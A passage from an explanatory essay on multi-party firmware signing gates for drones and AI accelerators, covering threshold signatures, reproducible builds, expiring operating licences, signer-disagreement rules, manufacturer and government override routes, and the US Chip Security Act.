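Making a joint ML-DSA signature is much harder. ML-DSA resembles Schnorr, but some of its candidate signatures would leak information about the private key, so the signer tests each candidate and starts again if it fails. Brandão and Peralta give the expected number of attempts as 4.25 for ML-DSA-44 and 5.1 for ML-DSA-65. A single signer can discard the failed candidates, but a group has to create and test candidates together without any member learning the others' secrets, and preferably without revealing the candidates that fail. NIST has also standardised signatures built entirely from hash functions. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone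 to find an efficient threshold scheme for these that works for every k and n with little stored data per signer.

Researchers have nevertheless built threshold versions of ML-DSA. *A Full Threshold NIST PQC-Compliant Framework for Distributed Trust*, by Sedghighadikolaei, Sun and colleagues, compares three earlier schemes, for two parties, up to six parties and any number. All three produce signatures that pass the ordinary ML-DSA check, but they depart from the standard's signing procedure. The paper's own system, SHIELD, follows that procedure exactly so that US federal certificate authorities could adopt it without a new security review. In the paper's tests, four servers produced a signature in under half a second, even over slow networks.

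SHIELD would be a poor fit for a firmware gate. Every server must take part, so all five signers would have to sign, and any one of them could block every update by refusing or by losing his share. A trusted party also generates the key, hands out the shares and is supposed to delete the original. The earlier schemes may be more useful here. A drone runs only the ordinary signature check, which works the same however the signers produced the signature, and the schemes' limit of six parties is enough for five signers. The signers would still be relying on new cryptography for a key that may have to last decades.

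In its call, NIST asks researchers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis, including schemes for ML-DSA, and requires that the ordinary verification procedure accept the resulting signatures. Teams first submit a preview, which is a plan of up to six pages, and give a talk. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds in 2026. At least three of them (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) concern threshold ML-DSA. Haystack is an attempt at hash-based signatures, and ATMACA concerns FALCON, another post-quantum method that NIST is standardising.

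The original timetable had complete submissions due on 19 October 2026 and a first NIST report in about 2027. NIST now says it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks, which ended on 13 October. The call is also meant to gather reference material for possible recommendations, not to choose a standard. A chip designer who must fix a post-quantum check in ROM before NIST finishes this work can use a list of ML-DSA signatures, or use a single ML-DSA key and hope that a good way to share it among signers arrives in time.

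### Trezor's combined signature

Several small devices already require more than one signer. Trezor's hardware wallets, which store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency, combine features of both constructions. The first code to run is in write-protected memory and checks the bootloader. The bootloader then reads two blocks of data that come with the firmware.

The first block, the vendor header, contains the number of signatures needed, m, the number of keys, n, and the n public keys, each 32 bytes long. SatoshiLabs, the company behind Trezor, signs this header. The second block, the firmware header, contains up to 16 hashes, each covering a piece of the firmware of up to 128 KiB. It ends with a one-byte bitmap showing which keyholders signed and a single 64-byte Ed25519 signature that combines their signatures.

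The combination is simpler than FROST because the signers have separate keys and not shares of one. If signers 1, 3 and 4 approve, they add their contributions into one pair (R, z), and the device adds the public keys that the bitmap identifies and checks

zB = R + c(Y₁ + Y₃ + Y₄).

For three of five signers, this takes 160 bytes for the keys and 65 bytes for the signature and bitmap, and the bitmap still shows who signed. Each member must prove that he knows the private key for the public key he submits. Otherwise the last member to join could choose a public key that cancels out the others in the sum, and then sign for all of them alone.

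Two features of Trezor's design would be unacceptable in a gate. SatoshiLabs signs the header that contains m and the list of keys, so whoever controls the SatoshiLabs keys can issue a new header with different signers or a lower m. Trezor also explains that on current models, the bootloader warns the user about unofficial firmware before running it. That suits a wallet, whose owner may want to run their own code, but a drone has to refuse to run such firmware, because the person reading the warning could be the one who installed it.

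Trezor's newest model, the Safe 7, can also verify post-quantum signatures in its write-protected first stage. The company says it is the first hardware wallet to do so.

### When approved firmware rewrites the check

Specter-DIY is a Bitcoin wallet that people build themselves from a standard electronics board. Its bootloader uses the list construction, with ECDSA signatures and thresholds the project can set. Vendor keys can approve both the bootloader and the main firmware, while maintainer keys can approve only the main firmware. Updates arrive on an SD card, and the bootloader copies each one into internal memory before checking it so that the update can't be swapped after the check.

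The project has also changed its signers, removing one developer's release key and adding another's, according to the release notes in Specter's *Mandatory upgrade*. The keys are inside the bootloader, so the change reaches a wallet only when its owner installs the new bootloader.

Tolkachev presented this bootloader to other engineers as a reference design in *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*. One asked what would stop firmware signed by two maintainers from overwriting the bootloader and its keys. Tolkachev conceded that nothing would on this chip, an STM32F4. The bootloader can write-protect its own memory, but firmware with enough privileges can turn the protection off. Two maintainers could therefore give themselves the vendor's powers by releasing firmware that replaces the vendor's keys.

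Tolkachev assumed that the keyholders would cooperate, and he wanted the scheme to guard against one stolen key or one person's decision. The designer of a firmware gate can't assume cooperation, because the gate exists for cases where one of the people involved wants to escape the rule. Suppose that three signers approve a drone update without noticing a few lines that replace the list of signers. The drone installs the update properly, the new code overwrites the list at the next start, and from then on the code's author can approve anything alone. An outsider who exploited a bug in approved firmware could overwrite the list without any signer's help, and his code would then survive a restart.

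The chip itself has to stop the firmware from writing to the memory that holds the checking code, the list of signers and the number k. Tolkachev mentions hardware support in the form of a protected environment that only trusted boot code can use, and registers that can be locked.

A locking register could prevent the firmware from changing the list of signers. When the drone restarts, the bootloader runs first, while the protected memory is still writable. If an update to the list is waiting, the bootloader checks that enough current signers have approved it and, if so, writes the new list. It then sets the lock and starts the firmware. Only a reset can release the lock, and after a reset the bootloader runs first again. To change the signers, the firmware can only leave a request in ordinary memory and restart the drone. The lock also has to block writes to the protected memory from every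 other component, or the firmware could use one of them to change the list.

The strictest option is to fix everything in ROM, but then nobody could replace a signer who died or lost his key. Another option is a separate security processor whose memory the main firmware cannot reach. Suitable parts exist even among cheap chips. STMicroelectronics' *Getting started with STiRoT (ST immutable root of trust) for STM32H5 MCUs* (2025) covers a newer family from the maker of Specter's chip. This family has a root of trust that nobody can alter and several levels of hardware protection.

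### Knowing what they sign

Hardware can require signers' approval, but it can't ensure that they carefully considered what they approved. Signers approve a hash of the firmware file, which doesn't show what the file does. The file itself is machine code, which is slow and difficult to read. Programmers write and review source code, which a compiler turns into machine code, so a signer who has read only the source code is trusting whoever compiled it not to have added anything.

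A reproducible build removes most of the need for that trust. Compiling the same source code twice often gives different files, because the compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or arrange the components in a different order. If the developers specify one compiler version and eliminate these differences, everyone who compiles the code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. Specter's *Build* offers a reproducible build through Docker, a tool that packages a complete development environment so that it runs the same way on different computers.

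With a reproducible build, the signers of a drone update could hold a signing ceremony, an agreed procedure for each release:

1. The developers freeze the source code and the build environment and send both to all five signers.
2. Each signer's own engineers read every change since the last version the signers approved.
3. Each signer compiles the code on a computer that the developers do not control and computes the hash.
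4. The signers compare their hashes directly with one another. If one differs, nobody signs until they know why.
5. Each signer enters the hash into an offline device that holds his private key, checks it on that device's own screen and signs.
6. Someone collects the signatures and tries the update on a spare drone before releasing it.

The fifth step uses a separate screen because an attacker who controls a signer's ordinary computer could display the agreed hash while sending a different one for signature. The comparison in the fourth step won't detect a tampered compiler if all five signers use the same Docker package containing it, because they will all produce the same corrupted file with the same hash. At least one of them should therefore assemble the build environment independently.

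The second step takes the most work, and busy signers will be tempted to leave it to someone else. If all five rely on the same engineer's opinion, the drone counts three signatures that reflect one person's decision. Signers therefore need their own reviewers, whom the developers neither pay nor choose, and enough time to read the code. Officials will press them to sign quickly, so they should agree in advance on how long a review gets and what they will do in an emergency.

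## Expiry, renewal and withdrawal of approval

A gate that checks only updates gives the signers no way to withdraw an approval. Suppose they approve a drone's targeting software and learn a year later that it mistakes some ambulances for armoured vehicles, or that a general means to use the drones against his own government. They can refuse to sign anything more, but the drones already hold software that passes every check, and anyone content with that software never needs the signers again.

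To withdraw an approval, the signers must control whether a device keeps operating as well as what it installs. Rollback protection and key revocation give them part of this control, but only if someone installs an update. An operating licence, which is a signed message that expires, works without an update.

### Old versions and revoked keys

Suppose the developers fix the ambulance fault in version 8 and the signers approve that version. If the drone has rollback protection, it raises its stored minimum version to 8, and nobody can reinstall version 7.

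The stored number must never go down, so chips often keep it in fuses. The simplest counter burns one fuse for each increase, so a chip with 32 fuses set aside can raise its minimum 32 times. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, guesses that an accelerator might have tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists rollback protection and key revocation, but Petrie could not tell from it how much space was left. Developers should save the increases for serious faults, because once the fuses run out, the chip can still install new firmware but can no longer reject the version before it.

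The minimum rises only on devices that someone updates. An operator who prefers version 7 can keep it, and the drone will still accept it. The signers could use attestation to see which drones had not been updated, but not to update them.

Revoking a signer's key has the same weakness, and it can also unintentionally block firmware that was properly approved. Suppose signers 1, 2 and 3 approved the current version under a three-of-five rule, and a thief then steals signer 3's key. If the drone revokes that key and rechecks its firmware at the next restart, it finds only two valid signatures and won't start until another signer has signed that version. The group could also deliberately revoke keys to cancel whatever those keys had approved, but an operator who wants to keep the old software can decline to install the revocation.

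### Microsoft's change of keys in 2026

Microsoft had to replace its Secure Boot keys on Windows PCs around the world in 2026. The PCs had carried the same Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011, since Windows 8. A certificate is a signed file that contains a public key and an expiry date. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that each PC keeps one list of signers whose code may run at startup and another of banned code and signers. Changes to either list need a signature from a more senior key. The certificate for Microsoft's senior key expired on 24 June 2026, its certificate for other companies' startup software on 27 June, and its certificate for the Windows boot loader on 19 October.

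The PCs kept working. Microsoft had told owners in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that a PC without the 2023 replacements would start normally and install ordinary Windows updates, but would get no new protections for the startup process. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*, one reason is that Microsoft could not use the expired senior key to sign new entries for the banned list. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, published after the October date, also describes machines that still boot.

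The expiry limited what Microsoft could sign, but PCs kept running code they already trusted. That was sensible for home computers, but a firmware gate needs the reverse. If signers' keys expired in this way, an official who liked the old software would keep it, and the signers could no longer ban it.

The replacement was also slow and uneven. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes it as one of the largest coordinated Windows security maintenance efforts, covering millions of device configurations. Almost all PCs shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates. Older PCs received them in stages through monthly updates, though some first needed new firmware from their manufacturer, and those running unsupported versions of Windows did not receive them. Firmware that HP released in April 2026 caused some of its business laptops and workstations to fail at startup or repeatedly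 prompt for the disk's recovery key when they tried to apply the certificates. HP has since issued a fix, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026).

An army that changed its signers would have similar trouble, with many drone models and some units that never received the update. It would need to distribute the new keys well before the old ones stopped working and test them on spare drones of every model.

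Another set of Microsoft certificates, which identify Windows Update's servers, will expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. PCs without replacement certificates will lose access to those servers. Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) notes that supported PCs can recover, because administrators can download the missing update from a separate catalogue. Any device that stops when an approval expires needs a similar way to recover, such as a port through which someone can load a new approval by hand.

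### Operating licences

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that a permission with an expiry date is the only reliable remote off-switch. The signers stop a device by letting its permission expire without sending a new one. A stop command is unreliable because the device's owner controls what information reaches the device and could block the command.

Petrie's 2024 design is for accelerators under export controls. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the steps by which a processor works. A regulator signs it, or several regulators do under a rule such as two-thirds. The chip then follows this procedure:

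1. After secure boot, it looks for a stored licence and checks the signature, the chip identifier and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It records the licence number in protected memory and adds the cycles to its allowance.
3. It subtracts cycles from the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts until it has another valid licence.

The example licence in the design allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under eight days. The licensing code is part of the firmware, so without secure boot the chip's owner could install firmware that doesn't require a licence.

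Petrie and Aarne add a minimum firmware version to the licence. If the next licence requires version 8, a drone running version 7 stops working until someone updates it. Without this requirement, the operator could ignore rollback protection and revocation and keep using the drone.

Recording used licences can also take up fuses. A chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year working life can accept a new licence only every 18 days on average. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that about 2,000 one-way memory bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. His main design keeps no record of used licences. Instead, the chip generates a random number, the signers include it in the licence, and the chip accepts the licence only if the numbers match. An old licence contains the wrong number, so nobody can reuse it.

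*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip that continues at reduced capacity after its approval expires, rather than shutting down completely. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical".

### Clocks and counters

A device can measure a licence in days, with a secure clock, or in work done, with a cycle counter. With a clock, the licence ends on a known date, whether or not anyone uses the device. But the clock needs a battery to keep running while the main power is off, and anyone who can stop it or set it back gains extra time. If the battery dies, the device loses track of the date and has to treat its licence as expired. Otherwise, an attacker could extend the licence by removing the battery.

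A cycle counter needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave a chip idle to save up its allowance, and they suggest requiring reports of use. Both of Petrie's designs make saving harder by erasing the remaining allowance when the power goes off. An owner could still stockpile licence files without loading them, so he proposes that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

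An attacker might also tamper with the wires carrying the counter's signal so that the counter records too little work. Petrie proposes comparing several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

### How quickly a refusal takes effect

Consider a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each with a 30-day licence measured by a secure clock. The renewal dates are evenly spread, so about 333 licences expire each day. If the signers stop renewing on day 0, the number still running on day t is

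N(t) = 10,000 × (1 − t/30), for t from 0 to 30.

On day 15, 5,000 accelerators are still running, and after day 30 none are. The owner gets 150,000 accelerator-days of work after the refusal, as much as the whole data centre would do in 15 days. If all the licences expired on the same date instead, all the accelerators would stop together, anywhere from almost immediately to almost 30 days after the refusal, depending on how close the expiry date was.

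These figures assume that the owner has no spare licences. If he has one for each chip, and the 30 days begin only when a chip loads its licence, the first accelerators stop on day 30, half are still running on day 45 and the last stop on day 60. A fixed end date in every licence prevents this delay. If a cycle counter measures the allowance and idle chips keep theirs, he could spread the same 150,000 days of work over 150 days by running 1,000 accelerators at a time.

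Seven-day licences would cut the work available after a refusal to 35,000 accelerator-days, but would require about 1,430 renewals a day, each with three signatures. The signers could approve many chips in one signed list or, more likely, let computers renew licences automatically. With automatic renewal, a signer would have to step in to refuse a licence, so the protection would depend on somebody noticing in time that there was a reason to refuse.

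Data centres with no internet connection can still receive licences. Petrie and Aarne mention data diodes, which are one-way links that let licences in but let no data out.

### Weapons out of contact

No licence length fully protects against both jamming and coups. Enemy jamming may cut off a drone unit at the front for days. If its drones have one-day licences, two days of jamming will disarm the unit. With 90-day licences it can keep fighting, but a general who loses the signers' support can also keep using his drones for up to 90 days, which is ample time for a coup.

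For accelerators, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as emergency channels. An army could also send licences to the front by courier if the signers could prepare them in advance. Signers can't do that under his random-number design, because each chip has to send out its number and wait for the reply. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so a drone would need this exchange every time someone switched it on.

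Tying the licence to a flight would help with some of these problems. A small attack drone may fly for less than an hour, so it could check its licence before take-off and need no contact in flight. The check would have to confirm that the licence covered the whole flight, or the drone might shut down over a town. A besieged unit would still run out of licences. The signers could give longer licences to units facing an enemy and shorter ones to units near the capital, but a general planning a coup could bring the units with longer licences back from the front.

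A drone whose licence has expired could still navigate and land while its software blocks the release of weapons. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls such a fallback a baseline ruleset, a simple and restrictive set of rules that a device reverts to when its licence or full rules expire.

### When the signers disagree

Expiring approvals give the signers more power, which they could misuse. One signer might block everything to extract concessions, or a majority might use its control of the devices against everyone else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine several rules for an agreement between states in which firmware updates change what AI chips are allowed to do.

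Under the basic proposal, a small number of major states or blocs would all have to sign each update. This prevents a majority from imposing changes on the rest. But it also lets any single approver block any change, even a new safety restriction that all the others consider urgent, so the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of risk for everyone.

Under a supermajority rule with five signers and a threshold of four, one signer can't block an update, but four can impose one on the fifth. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this, since the others could agree on rules that slowed down the chips one state relied on. Such a state would want enough votes to block a change alone, which takes n − k + 1 votes when k of n signers must approve, or two in this example. When a gate is used domestically, the ability to overrule one powerful participant is an advantage, and Aarne and Petrie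 acknowledge that it could help against concentration of power.

Neither rule ensures that owners install the updates, so Aarne and Petrie also give each update a limited lifetime, for example three months. A device locks down if its firmware expires before a new version arrives. Early versions might last only a month so that developers could correct faults quickly. Combined with consensus, however, expiry gives the obstructive signer far more leverage, because he can shut down every device by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie think it would be especially dangerous if a state found a way around the controls on its own chips and then let the firmware on everyone else's expire.

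Their solution lets a smaller group of signers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware without changing it. Suppose there are n signers, an update needs u signatures, and an extension needs e, where e is no larger than u. Then n − u + 1 signers can block an update, but it takes n − e + 1 to shut the devices down by refusing an extension. With n = 5, u = 5 and e = 3, one signer can block an update, but three must refuse an extension before the devices stop.

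This deals with the obstructive signer but somewhat weakens the gate. The general who is content with the present software needs only the three signatures for an extension. If three signers support him, the other two can stop him from installing new targeting software but can't ground the drones he has. The threshold for extensions, e, is therefore the number of signers he must keep on his side, and lowering it would make him safer still. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might prefer to keep the individual veto because they think AI development should go ahead only with the consent of every major party.

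Extensions can also undermine an update that everyone has approved. A group might agree in public to a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Attestation could reveal which version each chip was running, but the group could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it could not approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

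An irrevocable baseline ruleset limits both kinds of abuse. If one signer blocks all updates and extensions, devices fall back to the baseline and keep some functions. If a majority approves abusive rules, owners can let their current rules expire and use the baseline, which the majority can't revoke. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it would always permit computation on a small enough scale. They also consider it too difficult to build into early versions.

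Petrie and Aarne concede that if a baseline that nobody can revoke contained a security flaw, the signers could not correct it without the users' cooperation. Deciding how much the baseline should permit is also a problem, because a generous one lets owners avoid the controls and a very restrictive one is hardly better than none.

The last proposed rule is a ratchet, under which restrictions can only be loosened. In Aarne and Petrie's simplest version, updates are voluntary, so owners install only those that give them new options. A signer who blocks everything can then prevent improvements but can't disable any device, and a majority can't impose new restrictions on anyone. The drawback is again that nobody can make owners install a security fix, and the signers can't tighten the rules if a new danger appears.

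This ratchet works in the wrong direction for weapons. The gate should prevent a majority from loosening the rules by approving more kinds of target. A ratchet that permitted only stricter rules would do this, but the drone would have to be able to tell which of two rules was stricter. It could do so for speed limits or maps of permitted areas, but not for neural-network weights, because it cannot tell from the weights what the network will attack.

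A baseline suits weapons better than accelerators because a weapon's baseline can be very small. A drone that may only navigate and land has few functions that could contain a permanent flaw, provided the weapon-release circuit stays off in that mode. An accelerator's baseline has to allow useful computing and distinguish it from forbidden work. This takes more code, which makes a mistake more likely, and the signers can never force an owner to fix it.

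## Who can override the signers

A rule that three of five signers must approve a drone's software restrains only people who have no other way to get software accepted. The drone's chip holds the signers' keys and the code that counts their signatures, but a manufacturer designed that chip, a factory configured it, technicians repair it and an army owns it. A government may be able to give orders to all of them. Any of these parties could have the power to override the signers.

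Suppose there are several routes to running unapproved code, and route i needs the cooperation of tᵢ people. A plotter will choose the easiest, so the number of people he must win over is

t = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, …).

The signers' own route has t₁ = 3. If one engineer at the manufacturer can sign replacement firmware alone, then t₂ = 1, and the drone is no safer than if it had a single signer. Requiring all five signers to approve would not help. If the manufacturer divides the engineer's power among three people, but two technicians can still put the drone into a repair mode that skips the check, t rises only to 2.

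### The manufacturer's root key

If the ROM accepts firmware on the manufacturer's signature alone, the manufacturer can remove the signing rule. The simplest remedy is to store only a hash of the signers' list in the fuses, so that the manufacturer has no key the chip accepts. If the manufacturer then finds a serious bug, it must persuade three signers to approve the fix before installing it.

A manufacturer may not want to sell a chip that it cannot update. The chip could require the manufacturer's signature as well as the signers', which would let the company block an update but not approve one alone.

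Another option is to split the root key itself and let the manufacturer hold some of the shares. If signing requires k of n shares, the manufacturer must hold fewer than k so that it cannot approve firmware alone, and no more than n − k so that it cannot block everything alone. Under a three-of-five rule, both limits allow it at most two shares.

The gate could also go into a part that a different company makes. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, which carries data between an accelerator and the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own controllers to NVIDIA's NVL72 systems. If all of an accelerator's data had to pass through a gated controller, NVIDIA could not remove the gate by signing new GPU firmware. The buyer could then choose which company to trust, but the controller's maker could still remove the gate, so its root key would need the same protection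 as NVIDIA's.

### Writing the keys in the factory

Someone has to write the signers' keys into each chip, a step called provisioning. A dishonest factory could burn in the hash of a list that includes a sixth key, or set k to one. Ordinary tests would not expose the change, because the chip would still accept properly approved firmware and reject unsigned firmware, and testers cannot try a key they don't know exists.

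The signers' representatives could read the stored hash at the factory, compare it with the hash of the agreed list, and watch the machine burn the fuse that blocks further keys before letting the chip leave. But they would be reading the hash through the chip's own circuits, and a chip with altered circuits could return the expected hash while using a different one.

Aarne and Petrie propose a series of checks against altered circuits, meant for states that do not trust one another:

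- Manufacturing equipment makes only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorises a change.
- Each major bloc keeps an observer on site, alongside security cameras.
- An organisation other than the manufacturer tests every chip.
- Chance decides which testing facility receives each chip and which customer receives each finished device, so an attacker cannot steer a bad batch past a friendly tester or towards a chosen buyer.
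- Inspectors take a small random sample, for example one device in 1,000, for extensive tests and, in some cases, detailed imaging.

If inspectors sample a fraction p of the devices and b of the devices are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad device is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that sampling one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad devices. The same formula gives near certainty for 10,000 bad devices, but only about 10% for 100. Sampling at this rate therefore suits data centres, where an attacker needs thousands of accelerators, much better than weapons, where 100 drones might be enough. Inspectors would have to sample about 3% of the drones' computers for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100, and they would still have to recognise the alteration.

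### Repairs and changes of owner

A general could also bypass the signers through the repair state, in which a chip may open its debug port or accept test keys. He could report healthy drones as faulty and have cooperative technicians unlock them. To prevent this, the chip could require three signatures before it enters the repair state, or burn a fuse on entry that permanently disables it for normal use. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility that verifiably destroys them, though an army would then lose some drones it could have repaired.

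Ownership is a more awkward problem because buyers usually have the right to replace the keys, and an army with that right could replace the signers. The designer can limit the right by letting the army change its own passwords and mission files freely but requiring the current signers' approval for changes to the list of signers. A foreign government that bought the drones second-hand would need the same approval to appoint its own signers.

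A plotter might also acquire gated machines through a front company and move them where nobody is watching. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of devices, with random visits to check that the registered owner still has them and that nobody has tampered with them.

### Governments

A government can order a manufacturer to use a power that the manufacturer has promised never to use. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* describes how Apple resisted the FBI's demand for access to iPhones after a mass shooting in San Bernardino. iPhones run only system software signed with Apple's key, so the FBI could not simply write its own, which made Apple the natural target for government pressure.

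The signers of a firmware gate may be trying to restrain the head of the same government that is pressuring the manufacturer to override them. The manufacturer can resist more easily if it has no root key to hand over. The government could still order it to build new chips without the gate, but building and installing them would take longer than signing an update with a root key and sending it to existing chips.

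If there has to be a root key, its holders should not all be under the same government. The Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, shows why. It gave users strong encryption but let the government decrypt their messages with keys held in escrow. The scheme split each chip's key between two federal agencies, but both were part of the executive branch, so a president who controlled them could have reunited the parts. One leader would find it harder to collect shares held by a court, an opposition party or an organisation abroad. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states write protections against abuse of the controls into national law, or even their constitutions. Such laws would give a manufacturer grounds to refuse an order, though they would be of little use once a coup had succeeded.

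A government might also weaken the design before anyone makes a chip. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing a design makes this riskier for the government, but reviewers can still miss a subtle flaw. They therefore want designers from states that distrust one another to work together and justify every choice, so that any choice with no good technical reason stands out. They expect this to matter most for tamper-proof enclosures, because engineers can check firmware and circuit logic mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

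Petrie and Aarne suggest running the gate on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The configuration can be public, and the chip's uniform structure may make physical alterations easier to find. The signers could also choose among many configurations that do the same job, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which circuits to attack.

### Chips from rival suppliers

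If no single supplier is trustworthy, processors from several suppliers can check one another. Petrie and Aarne describe a device with three processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions. If one processor disagrees, the other two outvote it. A manufacturer that secretly programmed its processor to accept unapproved firmware would achieve nothing unless another manufacturer did the same.

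Aarne and Petrie consider a version for two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and makes one of the device's two processors, and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. The duplication would add to the cost, and in Aarne and Petrie's example the overhead from security measures rises from 5% to 10%.

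If two processors must agree, a corrupt one cannot approve anything alone but can shut the device down by disagreeing. With three processors and majority voting, one corrupt processor can neither approve nor block anything by itself. But Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may raise the risk that a single compromised one sabotages the chip, and voting would not help if that processor could, for example, interfere with the power supply.

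Another component still has to compare the processors' outputs, and whoever controls that component can ignore all of the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would put the component inside an enclosure that both blocs trust, or inside several nested enclosures made by different blocs.

This solution suits an international agreement about data centres better than it suits a national army. Few generals would accept a processor from a rival power in their drones, since the rival could ground the drones during a war. Two domestic suppliers would protect the army against one corrupt company, but not against a government that could give orders to both.

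### The argument over back doors

Proponents of these controls agree that hidden ones would be unacceptable. Petrie and Aarne require that their system contain no back doors for secret surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaws that let insiders escape the rules. They also require that outsiders be able to verify that it works as described. By contrast, many Intel processors contain the Intel Management Engine, a closed and obfuscated processor with functions such as theft prevention and the licensing of capabilities.

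The issue became public in the summer of 2025, when Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA and cited unnamed American AI experts who said the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). The regulators also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied having any back doors. Days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

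MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in a blog post that same week. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that any such control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and cites the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA does not object to optional monitoring software that customers knowingly install and control.

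The complaint about secrecy does not apply to a gate whose design and signers are public. The complaint about a single point of failure is partly right. NVIDIA's GPUs already depend on one company's signature, and requiring three independent signers would reduce that dependence. But a bug in the code that counts the signatures could open every device that used it. An operating licence would also add a new way to stop thousands of accelerators at once, and a hospital whose scanner relied on one would have reason to object.

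NVIDIA's demand for user control is the hardest to reconcile with a gate, because a gate is meant to bind owners even if they change their minds. Owners can consent when they buy the device, as an army might under a law requiring shared control, but they can't keep the right to withdraw that consent at will.

Foreign buyers would also worry about who the signers are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location checks need neither a kill switch nor a back door, but that NVIDIA still fears losing overseas customers' trust. Some critics think that tracking could push buyers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Such fears would be better founded for a gate, because it can refuse to run code. Having five independent signers would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer if all five were American. The buyer would want its own signers,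 with enough votes to block a change, and the right to test the hardware.

### American law and NVIDIA's practice in 2026

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on smuggling. A bipartisan group of eight introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Before exporting advanced AI chips, companies such as NVIDIA would have to include technology to verify the chips' location under the bill.

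One way to do this is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. If the round trip takes time T and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than

d = cT/2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year.

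The Act does not require this method. A version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 accepts mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic inspections. The Commerce Department can choose the method and has up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could hide the evidence.

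The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act and has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

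By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would cover advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would not affect an American official's use of chips at home, and it would not disable any chip. Chipmakers would have to track their products and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them, according to the Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

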